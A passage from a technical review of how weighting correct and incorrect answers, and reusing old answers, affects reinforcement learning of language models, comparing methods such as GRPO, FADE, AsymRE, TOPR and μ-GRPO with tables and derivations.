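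To isolate each property, they built two families of weights from the mean baseline. The first divides the coefficient of every failure by $\delta$, so $\delta = 0.5$ gives a negative-to-positive ratio of 2 on every problem. The second multiplies all coefficients by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, which keeps the positive and negative masses equal and gives harder problems relatively more weight as $\alpha$ grows.

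The first family still has the side effect seen in Tang and colleagues' runs. When $\delta = 0.5$, the two coefficients sum to $1 + p$, so the average step on fresh answers favours easy problems. When $\alpha = 2$, they sum to $1 - p$, so the average step favours hard problems.

### Results at 7 and 32 billion parameters

The smaller model was Qwen2.5-7B, which Decugis and colleagues first fine-tuned on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The larger was Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. The 7B model trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems, of which it initially solved about 30%. The 32B model trained on the same set without the easy problems, and started at about 50%. The tests were LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and two years of the AIME mathematics competition, which the reinforcement learning data did not cover. The table shows the 7B model's scores.

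| Training | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@100 | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@100 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 15.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 | 78.1 | 21.3 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 | 81.4 | 24.6 | 68.3 |
| Double negative weight ($\delta = 0.5$) | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 | 79.2 | 26.6 | 66.0 |
| Focus on hard problems ($\alpha = 2$) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 41.8 | 77.9 | 26.6 | 64.9 |
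| FADE (adaptive) | 40.7 | 68.2 | 44.5 | 83.7 | 28.6 | 68.3 |

Doubling the negative weight lowered pass@100 by about 2 points on all three tests compared with GRPO, though the AIME differences are within the reported error. Pass@1 rose on both AIME tests, by 5 points in one case, so extra negative weight did not damage transfer to mathematics in general. On programming, pass@100 still ended well above the starting checkpoint, though below balanced training.

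Extra positive weight ($\delta > 1$) made entropy collapse. Decugis and colleagues explain this with an equation for the change in entropy after one step. The equation contains the term $(m_S - m_F)\,\mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the current entropy. As printed, this term raises entropy when positive mass dominates, but they describe it as lowering entropy in the accompanying text.

The term should not appear when the answers are fresh. A non-zero average advantage adds a constant to every answer's coefficient, and by the on-policy identity a constant has no effect on the average step. Similarly, in YSS and colleagues' formula for the entropy change from a single token, giving every token the same advantage makes the change average to exactly zero over the tokens the model samples. The collapse is well measured, but its cause must be something these averages leave out. One possible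 cause is that the system generated answers and trained in parallel, so some answers may have come from a slightly older copy of the model.

Entropy was also a poor guide to diversity in these runs. It closely followed the balance of positive and negative updates but did not correlate with pass@100 or learning speed.

### Weight changes along one direction

Runs that put extra weight on negative examples improved quickly in reward and pass@1 at first, then stalled or declined. To find out why, Decugis and colleagues compared each model's parameters with their values before reinforcement learning. They focused on the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits, and measured how much of its change lay along a single direction.

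| Model and training | Share of the total weight change in the output layer | Share of the output layer's change along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | Under 10% | 62% |
| 7B, $\delta = 0.5$ | 88.5% | 96% |
| 32B, GRPO | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 32B, $\delta = 0.8$ | 4.0% | 45.6% |

In their explanation, correct attempts resemble one another inside the network, while failed attempts differ in many unrelated ways. When training sums the penalties over many failures, the unrelated parts cancel and only the shared part remains. In these runs, the shared part mostly lowered the logits of tokens that do not belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian and Thai text. This raises reward quickly early in training, but it can't teach a model to solve harder problems.

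An intervention supports part of this account. Resetting the last four layers towards their starting values erased most of the gains from extra negative weight, so those gains depended on the last layers. The same reset improved the GRPO run.

The evidence that a one-directional change lowers pass@100 is weaker. One version of the adaptive method FADE, described below, ended with 91% of the output layer's change along one direction. Its pass@100 was 80.8 on AIME 2024, less than a point below GRPO's, and 70.7 on AIME 2025, above GRPO's. Concentrating the change in one direction does not seem to be enough to reduce diversity.

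The 32B results also leave the effect of scale unclear. The extra negative weight was only 25% at 32B, compared with 100% or more at 7B, so the smaller effect may come from the lower weight. Decugis and colleagues report pass@100 under a fixed extra negative weight only for the 7B model.

### An adaptive schedule

The method they propose, FADE, changes both the difficulty focus and the balance during training. It tracks the average success rate $\hat p$ and the entropy $\hat H$ and sets

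$$\alpha = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{3(1-\hat p)}{2\hat p},\,1,\,3\right), \qquad \delta = \text{clip}\big(1 + \hat H - H^*,\,0.3,\,1\big),$$

where clip keeps a value between the two limits and $H^*$ is a target entropy. At a success rate of 30%, $\alpha$ is 3 and the masses peak on problems that the model solves 25% of the time. By a success rate of 60%, $\alpha$ has dropped to 1 and the peak has moved to 50%. The balance stays even until entropy falls below the target. If entropy falls 0.5 below it, failures get double weight, and the ratio can never exceed about 3.3.

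In practice the shift was small. A smooth curve fitted to one 7B run ended at $\delta = 0.80$, or 25% more weight on failures than on successes. Entropy collapsed without adjusting $\delta$, and pass@100 fell without adjusting $\alpha$. Replacing the two signals with the fitted curve also reduced diversity, so the timing of the changes seems to matter.

FADE had the best LiveCodeBench scores at both sizes, though at 32B it led GRPO by only 1.1 points at pass@1 and 1.6 at pass@100. A fixed rule that weights each success by $(1-p)^2$ and each failure by $p^2$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem, sometimes did as well or better. Under this rule, rewards dominate on problems the model usually fails and penalties dominate on problems it usually solves. On an older version of LiveCodeBench, 20,000 steps with this rule gave the 7B model the same pass@1 as 30,000 steps with FADE.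 At 32B, the rule beat FADE by about 6 points at pass@1 on both AIME tests. A good balance may depend more on each problem's success rate than on the stage of training.

### Open-ended answers

*EAPO* used medical questions in Chinese with a graded reward, whereas each attempt at a programming problem passes or fails. The reward combined format, similarity to a reference answer and a judge model's score, and an answer counted as negative if it scored below its group's average. Nearly every group therefore contained both positive and negative answers, so the problem of groups in which every attempt fails rarely arose.

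The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and varied the weight on either positive or negative examples from 0.05 to 5 while holding the other at 1. They concluded that negative weight determines the best performance the model can reach, while positive weight determines how stable training is. However, the two sweeps mostly cover different parts of one scale, the ratio of negative to positive weight. Varying the negative weight gives ratios from 0.05 to 5, and varying the positive weight gives ratios from 0.2 to 20. The table places both sweeps on this scale and shows their Rouge-L scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer. Where both sweeps include the same ratio, it shows both scores.

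| Negative-to-positive ratio | RJUA (urology) | CMD (general medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 0.293 | 0.147 |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | 0.274, 0.302 | 0.170, 0.173 |
| 1 (GRPO) | 0.301 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.335, 0.337 | 0.187, 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.263 | 0.194 |
| Negative-only | 0.327 | 0.194 |

The clearest result is that too little negative weight lowers scores on both datasets. It is less certain that 5 is the best ratio. It scores highest on the urology questions, but on the general questions the score is nearly flat from 1 upwards. Two urology runs with the same ratio of 0.2 also differ by 0.028, almost as much as the best setting improves on GRPO. The training curves support the point about stability, since the run with a negative weight of 5 reached the highest reward but fluctuated strongly towards the end.

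The adaptive method in *EAPO* keeps the negative weight at 1 and sets the positive weight to 0.2 times the current entropy divided by the initial entropy. Like FADE, it shifts the balance towards penalties when entropy falls, but it starts from a negative-to-positive ratio of 5 instead of 1. It kept entropy steady, while the fixed weights did not. Its average score was 0.664, compared with 0.662 for negative-only training and 0.655 for GRPO, so the gains are still too small to be a strong reason to use it.

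### Choosing which failures to penalise

A fixed ratio treats all failures alike, although penalising a likely mistake has very different effects from penalising an unlikely one. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, use the model's own confidence to tell them apart. They treat the language model as a classifier of right and wrong answers and fit it by maximum likelihood. The resulting gradient gives a correct answer the coefficient 1 and an incorrect answer

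$$-\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{D(x) - \pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $D(x)$ is 1 divided by the number of correct answers. In practice $D$ is unknown and has to be estimated. With one correct answer, a mistake with probability 0.5 gets a penalty of 1, and a mistake with probability 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.11.

These values replace the rewards in GRPO, which then subtracts the group mean as usual. Groups in which every attempt failed now produce an update, which reinforces the failures that score above the mean and discourages those below it. If a group consists of the two mistakes above, the mean is about −0.56, so training reinforces the less likely mistake.

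The earlier four-answer example suggests that rewarding a wrong answer can help. Penalising the wrong answer whose probability is 0.60 raises the combined probability of the two correct answers by 0.14 per unit step. Also rewarding the wrong answer whose probability is 0.05, by the same amount, increases that gain to 0.19. This helps only if the model already gives the correct answers some probability.

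Feng and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed all 16 in about 45% of groups early in training and still in about 35% at the end. Their method beat GRPO at every tested $k$ with both this model and Qwen2.5-3B, and the gains were mostly on the harder problems.

YSS and colleagues did the opposite and removed penalties altogether. They had found that clipping, the usual safeguard, could make training less stable. When they trained SmolLM3-3B to answer questions with a search tool, tighter clipping of negative updates led to collapse. Unlikely tokens tend to change most in relative probability, so clipping mainly removes the penalties on them. The penalties on likely tokens remain, and those penalties raise entropy. In separate runs on mathematics, training on all the negative updates worked quickly but then collapsed, while training on all the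 positive ones matched DAPO.

Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO) updates only on answers that score above their group's mean. In tests on questions that require several searches, it had the best score in five of six combinations of model and dataset, while DAPO, a competing method, collapsed in four. With Qwen3-4B on one dataset, WAPO scored 37.4 and the next best method 27.6. In mathematics, where the other methods were mostly stable, WAPO did not have the best score in any of six comparisons, though it usually trailed by a small margin. The competing methods may have been unusually prone to collapse, because the best GRPO setting the researchers found had a clipping limit of $\varepsilon = 9$, which never stops a negative update.

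WAPO did not show the loss of diversity that Zhu and colleagues saw in positive-only training. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored lower on AIME 2025 with WAPO than with GRPO at pass@1 (36.4 versus 45.1), but higher at pass@32 (76.7 versus 70.0). The pass@32 gap is only two problems, although the search tasks also showed no loss at high $k$. A likely reason is that WAPO subtracts the group mean, so the reward for a success shrinks as the model masters a problem. The reward did not shrink this way in Zhu and colleagues' run.

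On fresh answers, WAPO's average step is $(1-p)\nabla p$, the same as that of Decugis and colleagues' balanced weights with $\alpha = 2$. WAPO makes no negative updates, whereas the balanced weights give positive and negative updates equal mass. A direct comparison, which neither paper includes, would therefore show what the penalties contribute.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, keep the penalties on failures but raise the weight on successes, using a factor of 3. They work on long tasks such as web shopping, where most attempts fail, and argue that failures overwhelm the few successes. However, GRPO already gives the successes and failures in a group equal total weight. With pass-or-fail rewards, their rule also raises the weight on successes least when successes are rare, which is the case it was meant for. The best answers get a fixed advantage of 3, but a single success among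 eight attempts already has an advantage of 2.6. With four successes, the advantage of each rises from 1 to 3.

Extra positive weight may still make sense in their setting for another reason. Half of their training attempts are retries that the model wrote with guidance. Training then removes the guidance from the input, which makes these answers off-policy, so the balance between positive and negative weight affects the average update as well as its noise.

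### Difficulty weighting that adds negative weight

A method designed for another purpose can also add negative weight. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) proposes rules meant to make models learn more from hard problems. One of them, Linear-R, divides the usual mean-centred reward by the group's success rate $\hat p$, so each success gets the coefficient $(1-\hat p)/\hat p$ and each failure gets −1.

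In a group with at least one success, the two sides still balance. If every attempt fails, however, each failure keeps the coefficient −1 and nothing offsets it. Averaged over many groups of $M$ attempts, the negative-to-positive ratio is

$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-p)^{M-1}}.$$

With 16 attempts at a problem, the ratio is 1.0 when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 1.3 when it succeeds 10% of the time and 3.2 when it succeeds 2.5% of the time. The rule therefore roughly triples the relative weight of penalties on the hardest problems, even though it appears to change only which difficulties the training focuses on.

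Heckel and colleagues tested such rules on Qwen2.5-3B, which initially solved 2.5% of number puzzles. Linear-R and a similar rule, Plateau-R, reached about 80%, while GRPO levelled off at about 74%. When they changed Plateau-R to ignore groups in which every attempt failed, training became less stable and the result was worse, though still better than GRPO's. Lowering the learning rate restored stability but not the lost performance. Part of the gain therefore came from the focus on hard problems, and part from the added penalties.

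These penalties can also come too early. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved 1.3% of grade-school math problems, so failed groups would have dominated its updates. The researchers gave those groups zero weight for the first 50 to 100 steps, and the method ended up only slightly ahead of GRPO. The choice of weighting made no noticeable difference for two models that already solved 30% to 40% of their problems.

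Their theory supports only the focus on hard problems. In a simplified model, a problem's success rate grows in proportion to $p(1-p)\,\omega(p)$, where $\omega$ is the weight a method gives to problems at success rate $p$. If the total weight is fixed, GRPO's weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, needs the fewest updates to reach a target. The number of attempts needed to find a success grows as $1/p$, and counting these as well changes the best weight to $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which favours hard problems much more. But the model assumes unlimited attempts per problem, so a group with no successes never occurs, and the theory cannot explain why penalising such groups helped.

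### Why negative weight can preserve or reduce diversity

Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training kept all of the base model's pass@256 on MATH, while Decugis and colleagues found that doubling the negative weight lowered pass@100. The length of the runs explains part of this difference. After 500 steps, 91% of the change in the output layer lay along one direction under GRPO, compared with 92% under extra negative weight. The two runs diverged only later, as the GRPO run began to change in other directions. Decugis and colleagues tested the double-negative-weight model on the older LiveCodeBench after 40,000 steps of training. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but Zhu and colleagues also saw negative-only training deteriorate when they ran it for longer.

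The type of task doesn't fully explain the conflicting findings. In programming, a shared tendency to write text that isn't code is easy to penalize, and mathematics may have no equivalent. But Xu and colleagues also trained on programming, and their negative-heavy methods scored far above GRPO at pass@512.

The starting checkpoint probably matters more. Zhu and colleagues' base model could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so training could hardly raise that figure, and the best method was the one that lowered it least. The 7B programming model started with a pass@100 of 52% on LiveCodeBench, and GRPO raised it by 10 points. A high score there required learning to solve new problems, and an update that mainly suppresses a common mistake does little to help a model do that.

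The shift towards easy problems could also explain the fall in pass@100. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only loss gives every problem the same weight in the average step, whereas doubling the negative weight under a mean baseline gives each problem a weight of $1 + p$. Dividing each problem's update by $1 + p$ would restore GRPO's average step while keeping the doubled penalties. If pass@100 still fell, the penalties themselves would have to be the cause.

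## Reinforcement learning on old or borrowed answers

Most of the runs described so far trained on answers at most a few updates old. Many systems reuse answers for much longer or take them from another model. In those systems, the choice of baseline changes what the model ends up learning.

### Shifting the baseline

Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the answers and $\pi$ the model in training. Lowering the baseline from $b$ to $b - \delta$ changes the average update as follows:

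$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r - (b-\delta))\,\nabla \log \pi\big]
&= \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\nabla \log \pi\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] - \delta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\log \mu - \log \pi\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] - \delta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).
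\end{aligned}
$$

The KL divergence in the last line measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\mu$. The shift therefore adds supervised fine-tuning on all the old answers, including the wrong ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* derives the same split, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the extra term as imitation of an older model. When the answers are fresh, $\mu$ equals $\pi$ and the term is zero.

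The imitation term often makes correct answers less likely, even though a lower baseline gives correct attempts more weight. Suppose the old model gave the four answers of the earlier example probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 (correct) and 0.60 and 0.05 (wrong), and training has since moved them to 0.60, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. With $\delta = 0.1$, the imitation term changes the logits by −0.03, −0.005, +0.035 and 0 per unit step, which pulls the model back towards the wrong answer it used to favour.

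That pull is useful because the rest of the update does not weaken as the model moves. With the mean reward as baseline, the main term raises the first logit by 0.195 and lowers the third by 0.21 at every step, whatever the current probabilities are. The imitation term grows with distance from the old model. The shift $\delta$ below the mean also equals the total positive weight minus the total negative weight. Any baseline below the mean therefore gives a negative-to-positive ratio below 1, and Huo and colleagues proved that training can have a stable end point in that range.

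### AsymRE in theory

Arnal and colleagues use the name AsymRE for REINFORCE on old answers with an adjustable baseline $V$ and no importance sampling. They analyse a bandit, a task with a fixed list of possible answers, in which each answer has its own logit. If $V$ is below the old model's mean reward $V^\mu$, training settles at

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{V^\mu - V},$$

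where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers whose value of $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ does not exceed $\tau$ disappear.

For example, suppose the old model gives a good answer (reward 0.7) 60% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 10% of the time and a worthless one (reward 0) 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.52. Each round in the table trains the model to its end point, and that model then writes the answers for the next round.

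| Baseline $V$ | Good answer after one round | Excellent answer after one round | Mean reward | Further rounds until the excellent answer passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 0.4 to 0.52 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | Never |

Raising the baseline from 0 to 0.3 speeds up later rounds. At 0.4 or above, the first round eliminates the excellent answer and no later round can recover it. Arnal and colleagues prove that both parts of this trade-off hold in general. If the baseline is below the mean reward, no round lowers the expected reward, but the process reaches the best answer only if the baseline is also below a second, lower threshold.

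When $V$ equals the mean, all the probability goes to the answer with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$, which can be a common answer rather than the best one. When $V$ is above the mean, the outcome depends on the starting model, and the expected reward can end up lower than the old model's.

They also simulated a bandit problem with 100 possible answers and a mean reward of about 0.54. With a baseline just below the mean, the model kept choosing among many answers, but with a baseline at or above the mean, it kept only one. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 produced worse final models than baselines of 0.5 or less, and baselines at or above the mean left the model stuck on its first choice.

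Arnal and colleagues call this a phase transition, but in their formula the number of surviving answers shrinks continuously as the baseline approaches the mean. The decline looks abrupt when many answers have similar values of $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$, because most of them then survive until the baseline is very close to the mean. Long answers from a language model probably have similar values too.

### AsymRE in language models

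In their language-model experiments, Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, with rewards of +1 and −1 and eight attempts per problem. They updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers only every 250 training steps. They set the baseline to the mean reward of each problem's eight attempts plus a shift $\delta V$, which they varied from −0.5 to 0.3 for Llama.

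Training accuracy improved as the shift rose from negative values towards zero, and test accuracy showed the same trend more weakly. Accuracy collapsed when the shift was zero or higher, and sooner with larger shifts. In a separate comparison on Llama, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 were more stable.

That changes the weights only slightly. When half the attempts succeed, a shift of −0.1 gives a total positive weight of 0.55 and a total negative weight of 0.45, so the ratio of negative to positive weight is 0.82 instead of 1. The shift also means that if every attempt at a problem fails, each failure scores 0.1 above the baseline and the model learns to imitate it.

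Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost diversity, because a model that settles on one answer per training problem may do badly on other problems. Consistent with this, entropy fell faster at higher baselines. But the collapse could also happen because the logits grow without limit and damage parameters that the model needs for other text. The runs do not distinguish between the two explanations.

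With the same 250-step delay, AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher test accuracy. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later found a closer result. AsymRE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 46.4, but GRPO scored higher on all three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

The collapse at the mean reward also depends on having no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, each answer's reward becomes $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the best model under this penalty, that reward is the same for every answer, an identity that DPO is built on. Every answer's advantage over the group mean is then zero, so the average update is zero no matter which model wrote the answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* proves that, within a broad class of updates, the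 only other way to make the average update zero at the best model is to weight whole answers by importance sampling. Those weights become extremely noisy for long answers.

Lowering the baseline has a benefit even with the penalty. The guarantee for the mean baseline requires old data that cover every model training might produce. With a lowered baseline, the old data only need to cover one good model to guarantee that the trained model does nearly as well as that one. The proof lowers the baseline by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the proof does not support a fixed shift such as 0.1.

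### Which way the shift goes

Papers that cite AsymRE differ on whether it favours successes or failures. Decugis and colleagues write its weight as $r - (\bar p + \delta)$, where $\bar p$ is the group's success rate, and class it as biased towards failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* and *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* both describe a lowered baseline, which favours successes.

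The original paper confirms the second reading. It recommends a negative shift, about −0.1, although its formula contains a plus sign, which probably caused the confusion. Positive shifts made its runs collapse. Decugis and colleagues' findings about extra negative weight therefore do not count against AsymRE as Arnal and colleagues recommend using it.

### Tapering the penalties

AsymRE applies the same baseline to an old mistake whether or not the model would still make it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) introduced TOPR, which weakens the penalty as the mistake becomes less likely. The table compares TOPR with the alternatives. In the table, $\pi/\mu$ is the whole answer's current probability divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.

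| Method | Weight on a correct attempt | Weight on an incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only training | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE on old answers | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | $\pi/\mu$ | $\pi/\mu$ |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(\pi/\mu, 1)$ | $\min(\pi/\mu, 1)$ |
| TOPR | 1 | $\min(\pi/\mu, 1)$ |

The argument for treating correct and incorrect answers differently is that a correct answer's log-probability can rise only to zero, while a model can lower a wrong answer's log-probability forever and keep improving the loss. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight on incorrect attempts can fall to zero, but has none if that weight has any positive minimum. Correct attempts do need a positive minimum, because importance sampling would otherwise give a correct answer almost no weight just when it has become unlikely and most needs reinforcing.

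They also argue that a baseline guarantees stability only if it drops to the lowest reward, at which point failures have no weight. Arnal and colleagues found stable end points with much higher baselines, but they used a weaker standard of stability. In their analysis, the probabilities settle, but the logits of surviving and eliminated answers can keep moving apart. This is harmless when each answer has its own logit, but may cause harm in a network whose parameters also produce other text.

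Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on old answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in a single pass without a baseline or a reference penalty. REINFORCE improved the model at first, but performance then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's answers lacked the phrase that marks the final answer. PPO stopped improving the model because clipping removed most of the data. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Training only on positive examples was stable but also ended substantially below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's pass@1.

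Le Roux and colleagues built one dataset with 10% correct attempts and another with 50%, then used the baseline to vary the effective share of weight on correct attempts from 1% to 100%. Surprisingly, accuracy peaked at a share of 10–20% for both datasets and fell markedly above 50%. At these best settings, incorrect attempts had four to nine times as much total weight as correct ones before tapering.

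This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, whose runs collapsed at a ratio of 1, but TOPR's actual ratio falls during training. If it starts at 9 and every incorrect attempt becomes ten times less likely, the ratio drops to 0.9. A method that tapers its penalties can therefore start with heavy ones and still end up in the stable range.

This drop can happen quickly for long answers. If each token of a 500-token answer becomes just 1% less likely, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.7% of its old value and the penalty almost vanishes. The answers in these experiments had at most 512 tokens, so the best share of positive weight could be quite different for models that write much longer solutions.

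A test of plain importance sampling, which has no upper limit on the weights, suggests that the limit matters mainly when there are many negative examples. Plain importance sampling matched TOPR when about a third of the attempts were incorrect and the usual limit on gradient size applied. When 60% were incorrect and the gradient limit was much looser, the model trained with it produced invalid solutions 31% of the time, up from 12% before training, while TOPR still improved the model.

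Over several rounds of training, Le Roux and colleagues also tried keeping only one correct attempt per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. Part of this gain may come from training less on problems the model always solves, which contribute only one example each. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct attempts were scarce.

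### Is distance itself harmful?

Old mistakes differ from recent ones in probability, but they may also come from a worse model or have larger advantages. Huo and colleagues designed experiments to isolate the effect of probability. They use the term "remoteness" for how unlikely an old action has become under the current model.

In the first test, a model chose a number from a bell curve. The researchers placed negative examples at different distances from the centre of the curve and gave them all the same reward, and therefore the same advantage. More distant examples still produced larger updates. When the curve's width is fixed, the update to its centre is proportional to the example's distance from it, so an example ten standard deviations away produces an update ten times as large as an example one standard deviation away.

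Next, they started identical runs on the same data and changed only which negative updates remained:

- Removing the nearby negatives left the collapse largely unchanged.
- Removing or capping the distant ones prevented it.
- Scaling down all the negatives also prevented it.
- Moving the distant negatives' weight to the nearby ones gave only a partial recovery.

Distant negatives therefore caused the collapse in this setting. The result applies less directly to language models, which choose from a fixed vocabulary, because the push on a token's logit barely grows with distance, though it never fades. Huo and colleagues measured gradients in a small language model and found that unlikely wrong answers still produced substantial updates, but they did not repeat the near-and-far intervention on a language model.

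The controlled experiments also show that giving negatives some weight can work better than removing them all. Huo and colleagues placed the best action beyond the positive examples, in the direction away from the nearby negatives. As the ratio of negative to positive weight increased from zero, reward on new cases first rose above the positive-only level, then fell as the model overshot the best action. The experiments don't show how often real tasks have this arrangement.

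Their method, DRPO, keeps penalties at full strength until a wrong answer's probability falls below a threshold $\pi_0$, then multiplies them by

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0}\right)^{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how fast they fade. With a threshold of 1% and $\kappa = 0.5$, a wrong answer with probability 0.01% gets a tenth of the full penalty. TOPR is the special case in which $\kappa = 1$ and the threshold is the answer's probability when it was written. DRPO can use a fixed threshold instead, so it does not need the old model's probabilities. That is useful in systems that do not store them, the setting that *ASymPO* also addresses.

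Huo and colleagues tested DRPO on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers. They measured remoteness by the average log-probability per token to avoid penalising long answers differently from short ones.

| Training | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|
| Positive-only | 14.0 |
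| All penalties reduced by the same factor | 14.2 |
| AsymRE | 14.4 |
| A variant of TOPR | 14.4 |
| DRPO | 15.7 |
| DPO | 8.5 |

DRPO scores 1.7 points higher than positive-only training, which the other ways of weakening penalties barely beat. The differences are uncertain because the positive-only, uniform-reduction and DRPO scores come from the best setting in a sweep with two random seeds. DPO's share of valid expressions fell to 66%, while AsymRE, the TOPR variant and DRPO stayed at about 99%.

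### Over-suppressed answers as a warning

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied the same problem in larger language models. They defined staleness as the number of updates a model receives on one batch of answers before it generates new ones, and raised it from the usual 4 to 1,024.

With standard clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at lower accuracy because the clip removed an increasing share of the updates. Relaxing the clip restored the fast early improvement, so the old answers still contained useful information. But accuracy collapsed later in training. Before the collapse, the tokens of below-average answers had become far less likely than when the older model wrote them. In stable runs, their probabilities stayed close to the original values.

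Tian and colleagues stopped penalising these over-suppressed tokens, using a threshold of one ten-thousandth of the original probability, but the model still collapsed. Training became stable when they instead dropped the other tokens that came after the first over-suppressed one. The suppressed token therefore mainly signals the problem, and the damage comes from the text that follows it.

Their explanation is that the current model would almost never reach that later text, because the beginning of the answer has become so unlikely. A later token's probability, given everything before it, may have changed little, so the token keeps receiving a large penalty for a mistake the model no longer makes.

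This also explains why TOPR uses the probability of the whole answer. Under the relaxed clip, GRPO already reduced each token's penalty in proportion to that token's probability ratio, but this did not prevent the collapse. When an answer begins in an unlikely way, a whole-answer ratio also weakens the penalties on everything after that beginning.

Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, discards an entire below-average answer if it contains an over-suppressed token. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

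| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | μ-GRPO, staleness 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO recovers most or all of the accuracy that GRPO loses at high staleness, and it takes about two-thirds as long to train as ordinary GRPO. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates them and would hide any later decline. Some fresh data still helped. With the total number of updates held fixed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0 when it generated new answers four times and 45.7 when it did so only once.

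### How much staleness explains

The age of the answers explains a good part of the disagreement over whether negative updates destabilise training or are enough on their own. Zhu and colleagues trained successfully with only negative updates, but they made just four updates per batch. The collapses in this section, some of them on the same model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), came after hundreds of updates on old answers. Weakening or removing some of the negative updates prevented these collapses, even though the answers were just as old.

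Old data alone does not make a model collapse, though. At a staleness of 1,024 with standard clipping, GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it levelled off instead of collapsing. Collapse becomes a risk when old data is combined with penalties that stay strong after a mistake has become rare. Training on very old answers can therefore be stable in a study simply because clipping has switched off most of the penalties.

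Fresh data does not guarantee stability either. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only runs eventually deteriorated. YSS and colleagues' runs collapsed when they penalised only likely tokens, and tapering would not have helped, because it leaves those penalties at full strength. Staleness also doesn't explain why negative-only training failed on Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, which the models almost never solved.

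Arnal and colleagues varied the balance between correct and incorrect attempts at a fixed delay, and Tian and colleagues varied staleness while training on both kinds. Neither experiment shows how old the answers can be before training only on incorrect attempts stops working. The most direct test would use only incorrect attempts and vary only the number of updates per batch.

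## Experiments that change the weight on rejected answers in the loss

The penalty on rejected examples in a preference dataset can stay strong even when the model would almost never write them, which is the same problem that old mistakes pose in reinforcement learning. Several groups have changed the loss to prevent this, and their experiments help show how much weight rejected examples need.

### Unlikelihood training

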